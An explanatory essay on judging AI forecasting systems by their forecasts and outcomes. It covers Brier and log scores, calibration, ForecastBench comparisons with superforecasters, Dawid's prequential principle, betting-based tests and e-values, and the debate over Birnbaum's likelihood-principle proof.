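# Judging AI forecasters by outcomes alone, and what that leaves out

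## What does it mean to judge a forecaster by outcomes?

A forecaster says in advance how likely an event is, such as a 70% chance that a central bank cuts interest rates in September or a 2% chance that a certain volcano erupts this year. The obvious way to judge a forecaster is to compare the forecasts with what happens. Outcome-only evaluation considers only that comparison and ignores how the forecaster arrived at the forecasts.

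Interest in the method has grown because of AI forecasters. An AI forecaster is an AI system, usually a language model with search and other tools, that states probabilities for future events. By late 2026 the best of them did about as well as skilled humans on questions that resolve within weeks or months. People also want their forecasts of events that are decades away, or so rare that none may happen in a lifetime. Whether outcomes can ever justify trusting those forecasts depends on what we can learn from outcomes, starting with how to score a single forecast.

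### One outcome and many

Suppose a forecaster gives a bill a 30% chance of passing, and the bill passes. This doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, because events with a 30% chance happen about three times in ten. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Comparing the forecaster with a rival who said 60% doesn't help much either. The rival looks better now, but if the true chance was 30%, the rival would still look better three times in ten, just because the bill happened to pass.

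A long record is more informative. If the forecaster says 30% on a hundred unrelated questions and sixty of the events happen, bad luck is no longer a plausible explanation. The record grows as questions resolve, which means their outcomes are known and someone has recorded them. To evaluate the forecaster from this record, the judge needs a score.

### Proper scoring rules

The most common choice is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. On the bill that passed, the forecast of 30% gets 0.49 and the forecast of 60% gets 0.16.

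The score squares the gap because the plain gap would give forecasters a reason to misreport. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance expects an average gap of 0.42 if she says 70%, but only 0.30 if she says 100%. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds explain in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that the expected gap is a straight-line function of the stated probability, so the best report is always at one end of the scale (except when the true chance is exactly one half, where every report does equally well).

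Squaring removes the problem. Let *q* be the true probability of the event. With probability *q* the event happens and the forecaster loses (1 − *p*)²; otherwise the loss is *p*². So:

expected loss = *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *p*² − 2*pq* + *q*

= (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first term is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise. The second term, *q*(1 − *q*), comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, and the forecaster can't influence it. If the "true probability" of a one-off event seems like a doubtful idea, *q* can be read as the forecaster's own belief. The algebra stays the same, and she expects her best score when she reports what she believes. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

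The formula also gives a rough idea of how noisy the scores are. If an event has a 30% chance of happening, forecasting 40% instead of 30% worsens the expected score by only 0.01. But the score for the 30% forecast itself is 0.09 if the event doesn't happen and 0.49 if it does.

The main alternative is the log score, the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher is better, and 0 is the best possible. It is also proper, since the expected score *q* log *p* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*) peaks at *p* = *q*. It differs most from the Brier score at extreme probabilities. Suppose an event happens that one forecaster had put at 1% and another at 0.01%. Their Brier losses are nearly equal, at 0.98 and 0.9998, but their log scores, in natural logarithms, are −4.6 and −9.2. A forecaster who had said 0% gets minus infinity, and their average stays there however well they forecast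 afterward. The choice between the rules is mostly a matter of taste for ordinary questions, but for very unlikely events it can determine which forecaster ranks higher.

### Calibration and resolution of forecasts

A single average hides two different virtues. One is calibration: events given probability *p* happen in about a fraction *p* of cases. The other is the resolution of forecasts, meaning how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. (The word is unlucky. It has nothing to do with a question resolving.)

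Here are ten questions and three invented forecasters. Four of the ten events happened.

| Question | Happened? | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| 2 | yes | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| 3 | no | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| 4 | yes | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| 5 | no | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| 6 | no | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| 7 | no | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| 8 | yes | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| 9 | no | 40% | 20% | 10% |
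| 10 | no | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| **Brier score** | | **0.24** | **0.20** | **0.25** |

Ana forecasts the base rate, the overall frequency of such events, every time. She said 40% for ten events and four happened, so she is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which four to expect. Ben is also perfectly calibrated, since three of his five 60% events happened and one of his five 20% events did. His Brier score is better because his forecasts distinguish more likely events from less likely ones.

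Cleo sorts the questions into the same two piles as Ben and then overstates her case. To see what that costs, group each forecaster's forecasts by the number stated. The Brier score then splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution of forecasts + base rate × (1 − base rate)

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the probability stated for a group of events and how often those events happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the base rate. The last part of the score is 0.24 for all three forecasters. Ben gains 0.04 from resolution and loses nothing to calibration error. Cleo gains the same 0.04 but loses 0.05, so Cleo finishes behind Ana, who knew only how common such events are.

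### How ForecastBench works

The best-known test of AI forecasters against skilled humans is ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It compares AI forecasts with those of a group of superforecasters, people with consistently strong records in forecasting tournaments.

AI forecasting systems vary a good deal. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, described two that led the AI field in January 2026. The simpler one, from xAI, gave an early version of the Grok 4.20 model the question, web search and a programming tool, then averaged eight of its forecasts. The other, from the forecasting company Cassi, breaks the question into sub-questions, retrieves recent material on each and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews the reasoning and produces a single forecast. If that forecast is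 far from the price on a prediction market, where people bet on the event, a model can revise it. This last step improved Cassi's Brier score by nearly 0.01.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's original design. Forecasters see only questions that nobody can yet answer, which avoids the leaked answers that *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found in tests on past events. A new round opens every two weeks, and since a redesign in October 2025 each round has had 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from public data series, for example whether riots in the Philippines will run above their recent average. The other half are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, such as "Will a human step foot on Mars by 2030?" Forecasters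 give up to eight probabilities for each dataset question, for dates from seven days to ten years ahead, and one probability for each market question.

The final score weights the market and dataset halves equally, which gives a few questions a lot of influence. Dominus (2026) pointed out in *The Copier Line* that the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions count for as much as their 521 dataset questions.

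Comparing forecasters who answered different questions is harder. The 39 superforecasters forecast once, in July 2024, and newer AI systems have answered entirely different questions. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, introduced a difficulty-adjusted Brier score to make the comparison possible. For market questions, the market's own error is the measure of difficulty. On their 57 market questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market price had 0.1003, so their adjusted score is the difference, −0.0173. Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates the difficulty of each question and the skill of each forecaster together.

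Since March 2026 the ForecastBench leaderboard has shown results as a Brier Index, which is one minus the square root of the Brier score, expressed as a percentage. Always forecasting 50% scores 50%, and perfect foresight scores 100%. The institute's researchers first called the index proper, then withdrew the claim after readers objected. On a single question, the index is one minus the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so forecasters can raise their expected score by exaggerating. Kučinskas and colleagues showed that this incentive nearly disappears with ten independent questions. ForecastBench uses hundreds, so the error has little practical effect.

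### Where things stood in late 2026

Karger and colleagues reported that in the first round, in 2024, the superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096, where lower is better, compared with 0.121 for the general public's and 0.122 for the best AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By January 2026 the best AI systems were well ahead of the public and trailed the superforecasters by 0.017 on the adjusted scale.

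In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, the first named system to do so. The *p*-value for Cassi was 0.41, meaning that if its system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. For the other systems it was between 0.14 and 0.16. The data therefore fail to separate the systems from the superforecasters, which is a weaker result than showing them to be equal, and the institute accordingly claimed only that parity was likely. It also warned that its comparison with the 2024 human forecasts grows less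 reliable with time, and it planned a new superforecaster round for the fall.

Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has a stake in the answer, objected within days in *Not So Fast*, calling the human baseline a frozen snapshot of people working largely alone. It is fair to call the baseline a frozen snapshot, but the claim that people worked largely alone is overstated, because the superforecasters spent roughly the latter half of their nine days reading and discussing one another's forecasts. The firm also complained that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, need little of the judgment that market questions are meant to test.

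Its most interesting complaint is that forecasters can copy the market price. ForecastBench shows many of them the price from about ten days before the deadline, and Bastani and colleagues had found that GPT-4.5 mostly repeated it, with a correlation of 0.994 between its forecasts and the prices. A copied price earns the same score as the price itself, so outcomes alone cannot reveal copying, but a comparison with the price can show whether a forecaster added anything. Dominus made that comparison for 527 entries in August 2026. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for multiple tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the price, came closest to beating it. On market questions, parity between them therefore means that each seems to add a little to the market price.

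Other evidence is consistent with the July announcement. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reported that professionals beat the AI entrants in the summer tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus, but by a margin too small to distinguish from luck. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026), published in November, went further and said that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions. The safest reading seems to be that the two are roughly equal on such questions. Alexander argues that researchers now need to find out how far this success carries over to other kinds of question.

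### The questions nobody can score yet

ForecastBench collects long-range forecasts but cannot score them until the questions resolve. The results that Karger and colleagues published stop at 180 days, and a ten-year forecast made in July 2024 will not resolve until 2034, when the system that made it will be obsolete. The scored forecasts are therefore weighted towards questions that resolve quickly. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* noted in April 2026 that only a fraction of the benchmark's questions had resolved, mostly dataset questions and those with the shortest horizons. Of the 90 market questions put to the superforecasters in 2024, only 57 had resolved two years later.

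The forecasts people most want are often hard to judge by outcomes. Karger and colleagues list the chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon offensively in the next ten years among the most important forecasting questions. That question is slow to resolve, and the event is so rare that a "no" in 2034 would fit a forecast of 1% and a forecast of 10% almost equally well. The Forecasting Research Institute had already met this difficulty with human forecasters. In 2022 it brought together 169 people for a tournament on long-term risks to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. When it later checked their accuracy in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it had 38 questions to work with, all near-term ones that had resolved by mid-2025.

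## Why might only the forecasts made and the outcomes count?

Outcome-only evaluation treats Cassi's AI system and a superforecaster's hunch alike, which is convenient for anyone who runs a benchmark. There is also an argument that it is the right way to judge forecasts, even for a judge who could inspect how an AI system works.

The argument comes from the British statistician Philip Dawid, who set out the prequential approach to statistics in 1984. The word combines "predictive" with "sequential". A forecaster states a probability, sees the outcome, then states the next probability. Dawid's prequential principle is that a judge should assess a forecaster only on the forecasts issued and the outcomes observed, whatever method produced the forecasts. *Prequential probability* (Dawid and Vovk, 1999) distinguishes a weak form of the principle from a strong one.

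### The weak principle

The forecasts are *p*₁, *p*₂, … and the outcomes are *x*₁, *x*₂, …, where *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Under the weak principle, a test of whether the forecasts agree with the outcomes may use only these two lists, so it may not use what the forecaster would have said if events had gone differently. The Brier score and the log score both satisfy this principle.

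One reason for the restriction is that nobody can check how a forecaster would have done in cases that didn't happen. After a bad year, she could claim that her method would have done very well if the election had gone the other way, but that doesn't help anyone who relied on the forecasts she did make. The restriction also protects forecasters with good records from being judged on bad forecasts that someone imagines they might have made. In his lecture slides *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, Dawid describes the restriction as staying close to the data.

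The slides also treat the forecaster as a black box whose underlying theory doesn't matter. Often there is no theory to inspect. Dawid's example is a weather forecaster who gives a new probability of rain each day without following any explicit system, and superforecasters work in much the same way. An AI forecaster does have a mechanism, but a judge would struggle to tell whether 30% was a good forecast by examining a large neural network and a day's search results. The judge only needs to know that the method had no access to the outcome.

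The weak principle has a drawback. Suppose two AI forecasters give identical forecasts on 500 questions, but one has a fault that would make it answer 0% to any question about volcanoes. If none of the 500 questions was about volcanoes, both get the same verdict. That seems right as a judgment of their records, but it's a poor guide to which system to ask about volcanoes. Dawid says he aims to assess future performance by past performance, which also requires assuming that future questions will resemble past ones.

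### Two criteria that need more than the record

The weak principle may sound too obvious to rule anything out. Dawid and Vovk give two natural criteria that break it.

One of them compares outcomes with marginal probabilities, which are the probabilities a forecaster gives events before seeing any outcomes. Suppose a forecaster is predicting tosses of a coin whose bias she doesn't know. She starts at 1/2, and after *r* heads in *n* tosses she says (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The coin lands heads three times, so her forecasts are 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. Her brother decided before the first toss to give those same three forecasts however the coin fell. Their records are identical, but her marginal probability for heads on the third toss is 1/2 and his is 3/4, so a judge can't get marginal probabilities from the record.

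The comparison would also be unfair to her, because she would fail the test for having learned from experience. If the coin lands heads 80% of the time, her forecasts climb toward 80% and become very good, while her marginal probabilities stay at 1/2 for every toss.

The other criterion is the ordinary significance level, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the forecaster is right. This probability includes results that did not occur, so the judge may need to know how the forecaster would have responded to them. In Dawid and Vovk's example, two forecasters predict a quantity that can take any value, each by giving a bell curve. For the first value, they give the same curve, centered on 0. After that, both use a standard deviation of 1, but one centers each curve on half the previous value, while the other treats the values as unrelated and centers every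 curve on 2. If the value is 4 every time, all their forecasts are identical, because half of 4 is 2.

A judge might ask how surprising it is that the tenth value is as high as 4. For the forecaster who treats the values as unrelated, 4 is two standard deviations above the mean, and the significance level is 0.023. The other forecaster would have expected at the outset the tenth value to be near 0, and the significance level is 0.00027. The first level is about 85 times the second, even though the forecasts and outcomes are the same.

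### The strong principle

A judge still needs some probabilities like these. If 40 events happen when the forecasts implied 30, the judge needs to know how often luck alone would produce such a gap. The weak principle doesn't help with this. Dawid and Vovk note that it even permits a "test" that every forecaster passes, since such a test uses no forbidden information.

The strong principle adds a condition on how a test behaves when the forecaster is right. Dawid and Vovk represent such a forecaster by supposing that whenever she says 30%, a random number generator makes the event happen with a chance of exactly 30%. They call this collusion. She can still choose her forecasts however she likes, whether by learning from past outcomes, reading the news or changing her mind for no reason. A test obeys the strong principle if its behavior under collusion, such as how often it wrongly counts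 against her, does not depend on how she chooses. Some tests meet this condition exactly, and others only approximately, in long records.

This matters for AI forecasters, which may search the web before each forecast and receive software updates halfway through a tournament. Nobody could write down a full probability model of how such a system would respond to every possible history, and a test that obeys the strong principle doesn't require one. Surprisingly, several useful tests obey this principle.

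### Calibration

Calibration is the most familiar of them. In its simplest form, it requires the average of *x* − *p* to approach zero as the record grows. This is a weak requirement, because a forecaster can meet it by always stating the base rate. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid proved a result about a much stricter version.

Suppose a forecaster derives all her forecasts from a single probability distribution over everything that might happen, and updates it in the standard way as information arrives. A judge selects days by any rule that can be applied to each day before its outcome is known. The rule could be "days when she said about 30%" or "days after a rainy day", but not "days when it stayed dry". Dawid proved that if the rule keeps selecting days forever, then with probability one under the forecaster's own distribution, the gap between her average forecast on those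 days and the fraction of events that happened shrinks to zero.

The proof is short:

1. Given everything known beforehand, each error *x* − *p* has an expected value of zero and a variance of at most 1/4.
2. Divide the error on the *n*th selected day by *n*, and add up the results. The errors are uncorrelated, so their variances add, and the total variance is at most 1/4 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = π²/24, or about 0.41.
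3. A running sum of such steps, with zero expected value and bounded total variance, settles down to a finite limit with probability one.
4. By a standard lemma, if that sum settles down, the plain average of the errors goes to zero.

Nothing in the proof depends on which distribution the forecaster uses, so the test obeys the strong principle.

Being able to choose which days to check makes the test stricter. Suppose it rains on 40% of all days, but on 70% of days that follow a rainy day. A forecaster who treats days as unrelated will end up forecasting about 40% every day, and she will be perfectly calibrated over all days. But on the days after rain, she still forecasts about 40%, and it rains 70% of the time.

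Dawid was mainly interested in an odd consequence of the theorem, which is that a forecaster with fully consistent beliefs must be certain that she will turn out to be calibrated. If 80% of the events she gave a 50% probability happen, she has to put it down to chance, however long this goes on. Dawid thought this damaged the theory that rational belief is just a matter of consistency. He added that a constructed statistical system avoids this difficulty, because people use it tentatively and modify or discard it when its forecasts clash with reality. An AI forecaster fits that description well. Dawid had medical diagnosis in mind, and in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (Vovk and Shafer, 2023) he recalls that the work grew out of regular meetings between statisticians and doctors at the Royal College of Physicians.

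A more practical difficulty is that the theorem describes an infinite record. In a comment published with the paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane pointed out that no finite run of outcomes constrains a limit, and fairly complained that Dawid was vague about how much evidence should persuade anyone. Dawid proposed choosing in advance some pattern of poor calibration to which the forecaster gives a probability near zero, and doubting the forecaster if it occurs. But he admitted that he saw no clear logical principles for applying this in detail. Forty years later, Vovk reminded him of his statement that a theory is false if something to which it gives probability one fails to happen. Dawid called that standard "completely unachievable" and said he hadn't really meant probability one.

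### The standardized error

For a finite record, the judge can ask how large the total error is compared with what luck would produce:

*Z* = Σ(*x* − *p*) / √Σ*p*(1 − *p*)

The numerator of *Z* is the number of events that happened minus the number the forecasts implied. If the forecaster is right, each outcome has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), so the denominator is the typical size of the total error. If *Z* were a draw from the standard normal distribution, it would lie beyond plus or minus 2 about one time in twenty.

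This can go badly wrong if the judge fixes the number of questions. In an extreme case, a forecaster faces a series of fair coin tosses and correctly says 50% each time. The tosses continue until the number of heads is more than two standard deviations above what she forecast, which will happen sooner or later. Every question after that is about something certain, and she correctly says 0% or 100%. These later forecasts add nothing to either line of the formula, so *Z* stays above 2. If the judge checks after a large enough fixed number of questions, the forecaster is almost sure to look bad, although every forecast was right.

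Dawid and Vovk avoid the problem by fixing the amount of uncertainty instead. The judge chooses a large number *B* in advance, waits until Σ*p*(1 − *p*) first reaches *B*, and only then compares *Z* with the normal distribution. In the coin example, the sum stops growing when the certainties begin, so if it hasn't reached *B* by then, the judge never reaches a verdict. With this stopping rule, the normal comparison becomes accurate as *B* grows, whatever strategy the forecaster follows.

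*B* has to be large, which is a serious limitation for forecasts of rare events. Suppose a forecaster says 1% for each of 20 events, and two of them happen. The forecasts implied 0.2 events, so the total error is 1.8. The sum of *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.198, which makes *Z* about 4. Under the normal distribution, a value that high has a probability of less than 1 in 30,000, but the true probability of two or more events is about 1 in 59 if 1% is right. Raising the sum to even 10 takes about 48 forecasts of 30%, but about a thousand forecasts of 1%.

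### The betting test

The betting test works for short records too. A gambler starts with $1 and bets against the forecaster at odds set by her own probabilities. If she says an event has a 1% chance, a ticket that pays $1 if it happens costs 1 cent, and a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't costs 99 cents. A forecaster who believes her forecasts must consider these prices fair. The gambler is not allowed to make bets that could put him in debt. If he still gets rich, that counts against the forecasts.

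Suppose the gambler trusts a rival forecaster, who says 10%. He puts 10% of his money on the event and 90% against it. If the event happens, he ends up with 0.10/0.01 = 10 times the money he started with. If it doesn't, he ends up with 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91 times that amount. In general, each outcome multiplies his wealth by *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*), the rival's probability for what happened divided by the forecaster's. If 1% is right, the bet leaves his average wealth unchanged: 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 0.909… = 1.

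With two events out of 20, his final wealth is 10² × (0.90/0.99)¹⁸, or about $18. Other results would have left him with quite different amounts:

| Events out of 20 | Final wealth | Chance if 1% is right | Chance if 10% is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.15 | 81.8% | 12.2% |
| 1 | $1.64 | 16.5% | 27.0% |
| 2 | $17.99 | 1.6% | 28.5% |
| 3 | $198 | 0.1% | 19.0% |

If the forecaster is right, the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches $18 is at most 1 in 18. If the chance were higher, he could plan to stop as soon as he had $18, and his average final wealth would be more than the $1 he started with. But no series of fair bets can raise the average. The same argument gives a limit of 1 in *C* for any target *C*, a result that Jean Ville published in 1939. This limit holds however the forecaster chooses her forecasts, so the betting test obeys the strong principle exactly, even for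 short records.

Because the limit covers the whole history of the bet, Dawid and Vovk suggest using the gambler's highest wealth along the way. In this example, that peak depends on the order of events. If the two events came first, he had $100 after two questions and then lost most of it. If they came last, he was down to 18 cents before they happened, and his wealth peaked at $18.

The logarithm of the gambler's wealth is the rival's total log score minus the forecaster's. Here the difference is 2.9 in natural logarithms, or about 0.14 per question. A difference in log scores is hard to interpret by itself, but the gambler's wealth shows how surprising the record is.

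A gambler who fails to get rich shows much less than one who succeeds, because he may have backed a bad rival. Against the same forecaster and with the same outcomes, he would have ended with about 1 cent if he had followed someone who said 50% for every event. Surviving one gambler is therefore weak evidence in a forecaster's favor. Even if the gambler is a good one, a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject might still have been able to arrange to pass.

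### E-values

Statisticians have recently taken up the same idea under the name e-values. An e-value is a quantity that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. Large values are evidence against the hypothesis, and one divided by the e-value can be used as a cautious *p*-value. The gambler's wealth is an e-value for the hypothesis that the forecaster is right.

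Henzi and Ziegel (2022), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, used e-values to compare two forecasters. They derived the same multiplier, *q*/*p*, as the best bet against the hypothesis that one forecaster is at least as good as the other under every proper scoring rule. If one forecasts 1% and the other 10%, the hypothesis that the first is at least as good holds only if the true chance is 1% or less. That hypothesis is very strict, and two events in 20 are fairly good evidence against it.

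People usually want to answer a less strict question, such as which forecaster has the better expected Brier score. The 1% forecaster has the better score if the true chance is below 5.5%, halfway between 1% and 10%. For this question, Henzi and Ziegel's method multiplies the gambler's wealth by 0.10/0.055 when the event happens and by 0.90/0.945 when it doesn't. If the event happens twice in 20 cases, he turns $1 into about $1.37, which is hardly any evidence. So the same record can cast real doubt on a forecast of 1% without showing that 10% was better.

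E-values are attractive mainly because a judge can look at the results after every question and stop at any time. Ordinary tests don't allow this. In one of Henzi and Ziegel's simulations, a standard test was supposed to give a false alarm 5% of the time. When the judge also looked at three earlier points and stopped at the first significant result, the rate rose to 12%. This kind of repeated looking is tempting when a benchmark has new results every two weeks. There is a long-running dispute over whether the judge's plans for stopping should matter at all, and the answer depends on whether one accepts the likelihood principle.

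However, e-values usually need more data than standard tests to detect a real difference. In the example of the 20 events, the gambler's result corresponds to 1 in 18, which is weaker evidence than the 1 in 59 from the exact calculation for a fixed set of 20 questions. Still, when Henzi and Ziegel compared methods of forecasting rain at four European airports, e-values mostly led to the same conclusions as standard tests. In one comparison of next-day forecasts, the e-value against the weaker method passed 10 after only 9% of the Brussels data and 27% of the Frankfurt data.

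Vovk (2009), in a second paper called *Prequential probability*, proved that betting and conventional probability give equally strong grounds for rejecting a forecaster, so the loss doesn't come from betting itself either. Suppose that some pattern of forecasts and outcomes has a probability of at most 1 in 59, whatever system produced the forecasts. Then some betting strategy multiplies the gambler's money by about 59 whenever that pattern appears. A gambler who had bet on "two or more events out of 20" would have done that well, but the one who followed the 10% rival was betting on something a little different.

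### Forecasts several steps ahead

All of this assumes that each outcome is known before the next forecast, since a gambler can't reinvest his winnings from a bet that is still open. But real forecasts overlap. On ForecastBench, for instance, a new round opens long before all the earlier questions have resolved.

Henzi and Ziegel solve this by sorting the forecasts into separate streams, so that within each stream every bet settles before the next one begins. The gambler multiplies his winnings within each stream and then averages across the streams. The result is still a valid e-value, but the averaging weakens it. In their simulations, the test lost power even with forecasts only two or three steps ahead. A forecaster who makes a ten-year forecast every year would need ten streams, with one bet settling per decade in each.

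*The diachronic Bayesian* (Vovk 2023) lets the gambler collect sooner by settling bets whenever the forecaster revises a forecast, as in a futures market. Suppose an AI forecaster gives a 10% chance that some event happens by 2034, and the gambler pays 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it does. A month later the forecast rises to 12%, so the ticket is worth 12 cents and he has made 2 cents. If the forecasts are right, upward and downward revisions balance on average, and the gambler can't expect to profit from them. A large gain is therefore evidence against the forecasts, and it can come years before anyone knows whether the event will happen.

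The gain has to be large because, as Vovk shows, any sequence of revisions could come from consistent beliefs, since the forecaster might have received surprising news at every step. This limits what the gambler can learn from a single question. If the forecast rises gradually from 10% to 20%, a gambler who keeps all his money in tickets throughout only doubles it. He can't do better by buying more, because he would have to borrow, and the forecast might drop to zero the next month. A forecaster who never revises gives him no chance to gain until the event happens or the deadline passes.

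Vovk's full version also requires the forecaster to give a probability for every possible combination of future outcomes. Forecasting rain or no rain for a week this way takes 127 separate numbers, whereas a weather app gives seven. Vovk notes that forecasts like the app's would be much easier to test.

Even with the full set of probabilities, a long horizon weakens what the test can guarantee. Vovk considers someone who follows the forecasts when making a decision at each step, with a loss between 0 and 1 each time. Unless the forecaster has failed the betting test, this person's average loss will probably exceed that of someone who decided differently by no more than a margin that grows with the horizon. With 1,000 steps and a failure probability of 5%, Vovk's formula gives a margin of about 0.04 for forecasts one step ahead and about 0.62 for forecasts 100 steps ahead. The second margin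 is almost useless on a scale from 0 to 1.

In Vovk's example of what goes wrong, a series of decisions all depend on the same final outcome. The event has a 40% chance of happening, and the forecaster correctly says so at every step. Anyone who follows the forecasts bets against the event every time, and has a 40% chance of losing every bet. If that happens, someone who ignored the forecasts and always bet on the event wins every time. Even a thousand correct forecasts about one distant event give the judge no more evidence than a single forecast would.

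## Does the likelihood principle settle the matter?

Under the prequential principle, a judge ignores forecasts that the forecaster might have issued but didn't. That leaves open whether the judge's own plans, such as when to end the evaluation, matter. Many statisticians think they don't, because of a more general rule called the likelihood principle, which some of them regard as proved. If they are right, and if the rule applies to forecasters, then a list of forecasts and outcomes contains all the evidence, and nobody needs to ask how the judge ran the evaluation.

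### One record, two p-values

Suppose an AI forecaster assigns a 50% probability to yes on each of 12 unrelated questions, and nine of them resolve yes. A judge suspects that 50% was too low and computes a one-sided *p*-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if 50% was right.

If the judge planned to ask 12 questions, the results at least this extreme are 9, 10, 11 or 12 yeses. Of the 4,096 equally likely sequences of 12 answers, 220 + 66 + 12 + 1 = 299 have at least 9 yeses, so the *p*-value is 0.073.

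But perhaps the judge planned to keep going until the third no, which came on question 12. A more extreme result would then be a longer wait. The wait lasts at least 12 questions if the first 11 contain no more than two noes, which is true of 1 + 11 + 55 = 67 sequences out of 2,048, so the *p*-value is 0.033. With the usual cutoff of 0.05, the judge rejects the forecasts under the third-no plan and accepts them under the 12-question plan, although the forecasts and outcomes are the same.

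Let *θ* be the chance that this kind of question resolves yes. The likelihood function gives the probability of the observed result for each value of *θ*. Under the 12-question plan it is 220*θ*⁹(1 − *θ*)³, because 220 sequences contain nine yeses. Under the third-no plan the last answer must be a no, which leaves 55 ways to arrange the other 11, so the function is 55*θ*⁹(1 − *θ*)³. The 12-question likelihood is four times as large for every value of *θ*.

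In *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle*, Mayo (2014) states the principle for this kind of case. If two experiments concern the same unknown parameter and their results have likelihood functions that differ only by a constant factor, both results should lead to the same conclusions about that parameter.

| | 12-question plan | Third-no plan |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the result if *θ* = 50% | 0.0537 | 0.0134 |
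| Probability of the result if *θ* = 75% | 0.258 | 0.0645 |
| Ratio of the two | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| One-sided *p*-value for 50% | 0.073 | 0.033 |

Someone who accepts the principle looks at the ratio and ignores the *p*-values. Bayesians start with prior probabilities and update them on the data. They follow the principle automatically because the data enter their calculation only through the likelihood. A Bayesian who first thought 50% and 75% equally plausible would now give 75% a probability of 0.83 under either plan. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) presents the likelihood principle as one of the arguments for being a Bayesian.

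### Birnbaum's argument

Frequentists judge a statistical method by how often it would mislead people in repeated use, so they have to consider results that did not occur. In 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum published an argument that seemed to rule out this approach. He derived the likelihood principle from two modest principles that many frequentists already accepted.

One is the sufficiency principle, under which two results of the same experiment are the same evidence if they have the same sufficient summary. A summary of the data is sufficient if, once you know it, the probabilities of the remaining details don't depend on the parameter. With 12 independent questions and a fixed *θ*, the number of yeses is sufficient, because all orders of nine yeses and three noes, for example, are equally likely whatever *θ* is.

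The other is the conditionality principle, which goes back to an example by David Cox. A researcher tosses a coin to choose between two measuring instruments, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other with a standard deviation of 1,000. The reading is 3, and the researcher wants to know whether the true value could be 0. If it is 0, the probability of a reading at least that far from 0 is 0.003 on the precise instrument and 0.998 on the poor one. The average of the two, 0.5, describes the whole procedure, including the coin toss, but it's no use to a researcher who knows which instrument produced the reading. Under the conditionality principle, the result is the same evidence as if the researcher had planned to use that instrument all along.

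Here is Birnbaum's argument, applied to the 12 questions:

1. Imagine a combined experiment in which the judge tosses a fair coin, follows the 12-question plan after heads, and follows the third-no plan after tails.
2. Consider the results "heads, then nine yeses and three noes" and "tails, then nine yeses and three noes". If one of these occurred, the probability that it was the heads result is 220/(220 + 55), or 80%, whatever *θ* is. So knowing how the coin landed adds nothing about *θ*, and a summary that merges the two results is sufficient. By the sufficiency principle, they are the same evidence.
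3. By the conditionality principle, the heads result is the same evidence as nine yeses under an ordinary 12-question plan, with no coin. The tails result is likewise the same evidence as nine yeses under an ordinary third-no plan.
4. So nine yeses and three noes are the same evidence under both plans.

The argument works for any two results with proportional likelihoods, so it gives the full likelihood principle. Leonard Savage, a leading Bayesian, called Birnbaum's paper "a landmark in statistics". If the argument holds, significance levels and confidence intervals do not measure evidence, since both depend on results that could have occurred but did not.

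### Is the proof sound?

Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, disputes Birnbaum's argument. She says that treating a result as part of the combined experiment means averaging over the two plans, so the *p*-value is (0.073 + 0.033)/2 = 0.053, however the coin landed. Under the conditionality principle, the judge uses the plan actually followed, which gives 0.073 after heads and 0.033 after tails. Birnbaum's argument requires 0.053 to equal both of those values. Mayo concludes that a frequentist can hold both principles without contradiction and still draw different conclusions from the two plans.

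Gandenberger, in *A New Proof of the Likelihood Principle*, replies that Birnbaum's principles only identify which results are equal as evidence and don't require averaging anything. A Bayesian satisfies both principles without calculating a *p*-value, so the two can't contradict each other. No one can satisfy both and also use *p*-values to measure evidence, but that is the proof's conclusion, so it can't be used as an objection to the proof.

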